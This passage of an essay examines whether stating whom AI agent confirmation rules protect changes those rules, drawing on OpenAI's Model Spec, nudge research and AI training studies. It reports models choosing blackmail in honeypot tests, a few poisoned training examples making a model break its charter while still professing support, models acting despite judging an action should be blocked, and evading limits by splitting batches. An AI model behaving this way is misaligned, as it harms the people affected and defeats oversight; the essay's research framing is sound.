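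Such arguments have sometimes changed the text. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI adopted changes where they didn't. This is evidence that people can contest a stated choice, but only modest evidence, because OpenAI ran the survey and decided which objections to accept.

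The October revision is another example. OpenAI recorded in its public changelog that it had moved the principle on side effects, so the blogger thezvi could object soon afterwards. If OpenAI had changed only how it trained its models, outsiders would have had to infer the change from the models' behaviour. thezvi also disputes OpenAI's rule that users who ask the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse can later override that request by explicitly saying they want to. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Both positions are reasonable, and the disagreement is this precise only because OpenAI wrote the rule down.

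Stated reasons can also expose inconsistencies. If OpenAI named the protected party next to each entry in its computer-use guide, it would presumably write "children" next to age checks, and readers would see that the child can give the permission. OpenAI might have a good answer, but it would need to supply one. OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the three goals of the Spec. If it attached that goal to particular rules, publishers could find out whether the paywall entry is for their benefit or OpenAI's.

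Publishing a reason doesn't help people who never learn that an agent was involved. Priya may assume that Daniel wrote the email himself. Even if she found out, she would need somewhere to complain.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing why

The best-known case for leaving some reasons unstated is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He observed that people often agree on a decision, and perhaps on a modest principle behind it, while disagreeing about the deeper theory. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because ecosystems depend on them, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can all support the same law, which might never pass if they had to settle the philosophy first.

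American sentencing guidelines came about in a similar way. Stephen Breyer, who helped write them before he joined the Supreme Court, explained in 1988 that some members of the commission thought punishment should match what offenders deserve, while others wanted it to reduce crime. The commission left this disagreement unresolved and started from the sentences that judges had typically been giving.

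People could likewise support "Ask before sending" for different reasons. A privacy campaigner might like it because it lets someone protect third parties, a company lawyer because it creates a record of approval, and a user because it prevents embarrassment. If the team had to publish a single reason, the lawyer might object to any wording that implied the company owes recipients something, and the rule might never make it into the checklist. Sunstein gave other reasons for silence. People who lose an argument about one decision don't have to see their basic beliefs officially rejected. They can also change their minds later without giving up a whole theory, and busy people rarely have time to build one.

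This kind of agreement lasts until a case comes up where the reasons support different decisions. One such case is whether the user should be able to switch the prompt off. The user would like that, and the lawyer may accept it if the user ticks a box, but the campaigner will object because the third party hasn't agreed. Without a stated reason, whoever programs the settings page will decide whether to allow it.

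Sunstein recognised that people can agree on something unjust, and that a deeper theory can sometimes reveal confusion or bias. He was also writing mainly about judges, who normally hear from both sides and publish at least narrow grounds for their decisions. A product team can agree completely without hearing from anyone in Priya's position.

His argument is a much stronger objection to demanding a complete ethical theory than to naming the people a rule protects. The campaigner and the lawyer could both accept the statement "this prompt is for the user's benefit and does not protect people mentioned in the message", even though one would regret it and the other would be relieved. OpenAI seems to take a similar view. It says published rules help people coordinate even when they disagree, but also that its staff often reached real consensus once they had written the trade-offs down precisely.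 Strangers might find this harder, since they don't share an employer as OpenAI's staff do.

### Length, loopholes and afterthoughts

Short checklists are easier to use. OpenAI's guide covers nineteen kinds of action, and giving each one the five parts in the table above would produce 95 statements. A deployer in a hurry might not read any of them. One solution is to keep the reasons separate. OpenAI's Model Spec uses separate blocks for commentary that doesn't instruct the model, and a deployer could similarly paste a one-line rule into an agent's instructions and link to the explanation. The model would then have to handle unusual cases without the reason, so this shortens the checklist but loses some of the benefit.

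People can also exploit a stated threshold by staying just below it. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and so many people split their deposits to avoid the report that Congress made this a crime in 1986. A spammer who knows that an agent asks before messaging more than ten people can have it write to nine at a time, and a fraudster who knows that it asks before spending $100 can charge $99.

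Keeping a threshold secret gives limited protection, because anyone with an account can find it by trying different amounts. Stating the reason for a rule can help make it harder to evade. If the rule exists to protect people from mass mailings, sending a dozen batches of nine to stay under the limit defeats its purpose, and a model given that reason has grounds to stop. As thezvi mentions, the October 2026 Spec includes a note that the model shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. Where fraud is a serious risk, a developer could publish the reason for the rule and whom it protects, but keep the exact figure private.

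A further objection is that a stated reason may not be the real one. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. Companies have the same weakness, and legal and reputational concerns give them further reason to present their choices favourably. If engineers require a prompt for CAPTCHAs because it was easy to build, someone may later record the reason as "to protect websites from automated abuse", and that respectable explanation may discourage critics from asking further questions.

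Even a reason invented afterwards gives critics a claim to test. If OpenAI wrote that the message prompt protects recipients, people could fairly ask why the agent shows it only to the sender. They could show that the rule doesn't serve its stated purpose without knowing the company's true motive. To learn the motive, they would need to know what the team discussed before it chose the rule, which a changelog doesn't record.

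## Evidence on whether stating a choice changes it

If OpenAI had to write "protects the sender, not the people the message describes" next to its rule on messages, someone on the team might rewrite the rule, or everyone might agree that the description was accurate and leave the rule alone. There appears to be no published experiment testing which happens with guidance for AI agents. The evidence is indirect and comes from software developers who read a code of ethics, people who learned about a default before they chose, and models that received reasons in training.

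### Developers who read a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code changes such decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest learned that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version, and could open the full text.

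Everyone then responded to the same 11 short cases, choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. In one case, a developer could finish some work by downloading the company's data to a personal hard drive or by staying late at the office. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any case, for students or professionals. In the hard-drive case, 84 per cent of professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code.

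The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In a case about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of those who hadn't. With about 50 people in each group and 11 cases tested, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. Students showed almost no gap on the same case (45 and 47 per cent), so chance probably explains at least part of the professionals' result.

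The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement. Neither is much like a note beside a specific rule. Developers can read in a profession-wide code that they should respect privacy, but they won't learn from it that their email prompt leaves the decision about Priya's diagnosis to Daniel.

One result hints that specific examples work better. A case about software that cheats a test resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars reduced their emissions only when they detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to build the software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. But McNamara and colleagues didn't randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

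### Practitioners who design a checklist

A written choice might do more for a team than for one person reading alone, because it gives colleagues something to argue about. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews, then two rounds of workshops with 38 people, who suggested changes to a draft checklist on sticky notes and used coloured dots to mark the items their team would find easy or hard. The second group also discussed storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly.

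Participants said that fairness problems came up mostly when somebody on the team happened to care about them. Speaking up could be risky, since nobody wanted to be the person who held up a launch, and some worried about their careers. They thought a checklist would help by making questions about fairness a normal part of the process. On a team building an email agent, an item such as "Who else does this message affect?" would let a junior engineer raise Priya's case without seeming obstructive.

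The researchers therefore wrote items to start discussions. Under one item, a team examines possible harms to different groups of people and weighs them against the expected benefits for each group. The researchers avoided numerical targets because participants expected teams to meet the number without making the system any fairer. Participants also worried about box-ticking. One recalled colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly concluded that their software was secure.

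Madaio and colleagues didn't test whether using the checklist changed teams' decisions. They planned to try it with teams, and *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looks at how practitioners adapt it to their own work. The 48 participants in the first study had answered recruiting messages about the project, so they probably cared more about fairness than most of their colleagues. They still doubted that a checklist would change much unless managers gave them time for it, and one said that competitors released something every week.

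Participants also found it hard to consult the people a product affects. The researchers give the example of predictive policing, where designers might interview the police who use the system but nobody from the neighbourhoods they patrol. A team could likewise write "colleagues mentioned in the message" on its form and never ask a colleague, though the form would still show which group the team had named and failed to consult.

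### Users who know about the default

George Loewenstein and colleagues found in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015) that defaults still influenced people's choices after they knew about them. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out the medical care a person wants if they become too ill to say. Some received a form that already favoured comfort, and others one that favoured staying alive as long as possible. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose and others afterwards, and let people revise their answers.

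In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people could contribute money to reducing carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect.

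Bruns and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to people like Priya, because its default favoured people who weren't taking part. A developer could apparently announce that its agent leaves other people's health out of messages, explain that this protects them, and expect many users to keep the setting. But announcing a default that favours the user at other people's expense would probably do little to weaken it either. Participants in both experiments made a single decision in an artificial setting, and people who use an agent every day may behave differently.

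An unchanged choice can mean several things. Suppose an email agent sends short messages without asking the user first, and its welcome screen states that this saves time but doesn't protect the people mentioned in the messages. A user who keeps the setting may agree with it. She may also have skipped the screen, or she may have read it and disliked the setting but never got round to changing it. Or she may have taken the default as advice from people who know more about agents than she does.

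Loewenstein and colleagues' design helps separate agreement from other explanations. They randomly assigned people to opposite defaults, so the two groups should have held similar views about medical care beforehand. If everyone had simply followed those views, the two groups would have made similar choices.

A developer could do the same with the email agent. Suppose it shows 1,000 new users the same explanation, but starts half of them with an agent that asks before sending and half with one that doesn't. A month later, 85 per cent of the first group have the agent ask, compared with 20 per cent of the second. The difference of 65 percentage points comes from the starting setting. A developer that looked only at the second group might report that 80 per cent of informed users preferred not to be asked.

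To tell inattention from inertia, the developer could ask a sample of users what the setting does. Those who can't say probably never read the screen. If users describe it correctly, dislike it and still haven't changed it, the developer could offer them a single button that changes it. None of this would show what the people in the messages think, since they never see the screen.

### Models that learn the reasons

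*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether including reasons in training changes how a model acts. The tests used scenarios called honeypots, which give an AI a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then generated new examples using extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values as it answered, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, but training on the second reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

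In a third set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution. The AI itself faced no temptation. This set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest honeypot set, yet it worked equally well on the honeypots and better on a wider test of behaviour. So what the model learned from giving advice carried over to situations in which it had to act.

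The result is good evidence that examples of right action aren't always enough. Claude drafted each answer in the advice examples, then rewrote it to fit the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the trained model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. The rewriting may have given the answers better reasons, but it may also have improved them in other ways that explain part of the model's better behaviour.

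Anthropic also designed the training and the tests. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail people, but whether an email may mention a colleague's illness is less clear-cut. A model could become much better at refusing obvious wrongs without becoming any better at noticing a case like Priya's.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. A charter gives each run to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. The obvious alternative is to hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on many documents about assistants that follow the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

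In cases where the two policies disagreed, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the one the charter required. The new model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, though, its answers showed about as much knowledge of the charter and support for it as the first model's did.

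A developer could have the same problem with an email agent. The developer might train the model on hundreds of pages about protecting people who don't use the agent, then include a few examples of the agent forwarding a whole email thread because the user is in a hurry. The model could then explain the principle correctly and still forward whole threads. Asking the model about its values wouldn't reveal the fault, so the developer would have to test what it sends.

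Baines and colleagues also looked at whether models followed rules that the worked examples never demonstrated. In this test, the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 19 per cent of the time without the charter documents and 53 per cent with them. A smaller model improved from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing an assistant applying them.

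These results are limited because the researchers ran most versions of the training only once, the setting is simple, and developers may have better methods than the public ones the researchers used. The charter is also mostly a procedure for ranking crews, so the experiments test whether a model absorbs written principles, but only partly test whether it benefits from knowing the reasons behind them.

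Values that a model learns from documents may also fade during later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from such documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude's improvement from documents about its constitution survived its later training. This may be because Anthropic's later training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Baines and colleagues likewise conclude that such documents help when later training demonstrates everything the developer wants.

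Later training may well discourage confirmation prompts. If a developer explains to a model why it should pause for outsiders, but then rewards it for finishing tasks without interruptions, the model might understand the explanation and still not pause.

### When a model's verdict doesn't control its action

An agent could also recognise a problem in a particular case and go ahead anyway. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied this in three mid-sized models, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, whose internal workings researchers can inspect and alter. They built simulated workplace tasks in which the model's tools could carry out an action the stated policy prohibited. In one version, the model had to judge whether to allow or block the action. In the other, it had to choose its next step from a list that included the action.

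In all 60 test scenarios, Gemma judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. Mistral did so in 35 and Qwen in 16.

To find out why, the researchers altered the numbers inside each model as it worked. They found an adjustment that reliably pushed the model's verdict towards "block", and applied it while the model was choosing an action. They compared it with an equally large adjustment derived from the model's choices of action. At the main strength they tested, the verdict adjustment had 1 to 4 per cent as much effect on those choices as the action adjustment.

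That comparison favours the second adjustment, since the researchers derived it from the thing they were measuring. But they also had the model give its verdict and choose an action in one continuous text. The adjustment strongly affected the verdict, but its effect on the later action was no clearer than that of a random adjustment. The models still carried information about whether the action was safe when they chose what to do, so the result wasn't due to losing that information.

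Written words had much more influence. When Chen and colleagues put "Safety judgment: BLOCK" in the prompt instead of "Safety judgment: ALLOW", all three models shifted strongly away from the prohibited action. The models therefore responded to judgements they could read, but a developer can't assume that better internal recognition of danger will lead to safer actions.

The models also didn't carry out any actions in this study. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the items on a fixed list. Larger commercial models with more training as agents might connect judgement and action better.

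The result for the written cue is encouraging for deployers, who often can't retrain a model but can add a sentence to its instructions. However, the researchers gave a verdict without a reason. To test whether a reason matters, a study could give one agent the rule "leave health details out of messages" and another the same rule with the explanation "because the person concerned can't see the draft". Both agents could then handle cases the rule doesn't cover, such as a colleague's divorce or a neighbour's debts. If the second agent protected people's privacy more often, the explanation would have changed its behaviour.

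### Rules that companies have revised

Published guidance changes often, so its history might include a case where a stated reason or a public objection changed a rule. A revision would count as evidence only if it came after the reason or objection and made the agent treat at least one action differently. The company would also need to link the revision to the reason or objection, or leave enough of a record for someone else to do so.

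| Revision | Did a rule change? | What seems to have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortened the safety section of its computer-use guide and moved the action list to another page | No | Editing |
| OpenAI let deployers write some confirmation rules, starting with GPT-5.4 | Yes, and so did who sets the rules | Faster corrections and a better fit with deployers' products |
| Anthropic's browser extension went from asking about purchases to not making them | Yes | Unclear, perhaps security |
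| Claude Code replaced most approval prompts with an automated check | Yes | Evidence that users approved almost everything, and a wish for fewer interruptions |
| OpenAI let explicit instructions override its principle on side effects | Yes | Part of a wider reorganisation; the blogger thezvi objected afterwards |

None of these clearly qualifies. The change to Claude Code comes closest, because Anthropic gathered evidence that the old prompts weren't achieving their purpose. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the product less tiresome. And although it changed how it protects users, its announcements don't show that it reconsidered whom to protect.

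OpenAI's collective alignment survey led to changes in the Model Spec, but it asked about models' behaviour in general, not about when an agent should stop for confirmation. OpenAI also says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, through forms, published criticism and more democratic efforts to gather views. It lists public comments among four regular causes of revision, along with problems its staff notice, changes to its other policies, and new products. Without a record that matches comments to edits, outsiders can't tell how many of these changes altered rules and how many only clarified the wording.

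OpenAI gives one example of advice that outlived its usefulness. The Spec used to include advice that models show their work on hard calculations before answering, to make up for a weakness in earlier models. Newer models learn to do this on their own. Because the advice had a clear purpose, OpenAI could see when it was no longer needed. But that purpose depended on a fact about what models could do, so dropping the advice didn't require anyone to change their mind about whose interests count.

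The record may also miss the most important cases. If a team writes down whom a draft rule protects, notices that the rule leaves someone out and fixes it before publication, outsiders will see only the final version.

### An experiment on the rules themselves

To test directly whether stating a choice changes it, researchers could recruit 300 people who build agents, divide them at random into three groups and ask them to write confirmation rules. Everyone would get the same description of an email and shopping agent, error rates and list of 20 types of action. For each type, they would decide whether the agent should go ahead, ask, change its plan or refuse.

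The first group only writes the rules. The second also writes down the technical fault each rule guards against. The third lists everyone who could lose from the action and what each could lose. The second group is necessary because extra writing makes people think for longer, which alone might change their rules.

The researchers would then apply each person's rules to the same 60 specific actions. Twenty could mainly harm the user, such as buying the wrong printer. Another 20 could mainly harm someone else, such as sending Daniel's email, and the last 20 would be harmless. The staff who work out what each rule requires shouldn't know which group its author was in. The results might look like these invented averages:

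| Actions that trigger a safeguard, out of 20 | Rules only | Rules and technical faults | Rules and affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could harm the user | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Could harm someone else | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Harmless | 4 | 4 | 5 |

This pattern would suggest that the authors' choices changed because they named the affected people, not because they thought for longer. If the third group's figure for harmless actions had also risen to 11, the exercise might only have made its members more cautious about everything. The researchers should also count each type of safeguard separately, because a draft that leaves out the diagnosis protects Priya much better than a prompt to Daniel does.

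With 100 authors in each group, the experiment would usually detect an average difference of about two actions out of 20, assuming that authors' totals typically vary by about five. A null result could have more than one explanation. If all three groups protected outsiders in 17 cases out of 20, the authors didn't need a reminder. If the third group named the outsiders and still left them unprotected, its members had either considered those people and given them little weight, or trusted the agent not to make mistakes. The researchers could ask them which it was.

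Volunteers in an experiment don't lose sales when an agent asks too many questions, so a test inside a company would be more realistic. The company could have half its product teams name the people affected by each new rule, then compare the two groups' rules that reach customers. It could also give both sets of rules to the same model and record what the model does, since a model's description of its principles doesn't reliably predict its actions.

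Even a large difference wouldn't show which rules were better. To find that out, the researchers would need to present the outcomes to users and to people in Priya's position, and ask each group which rules they would accept if they didn't know whether they would be sending the message or appearing in it.
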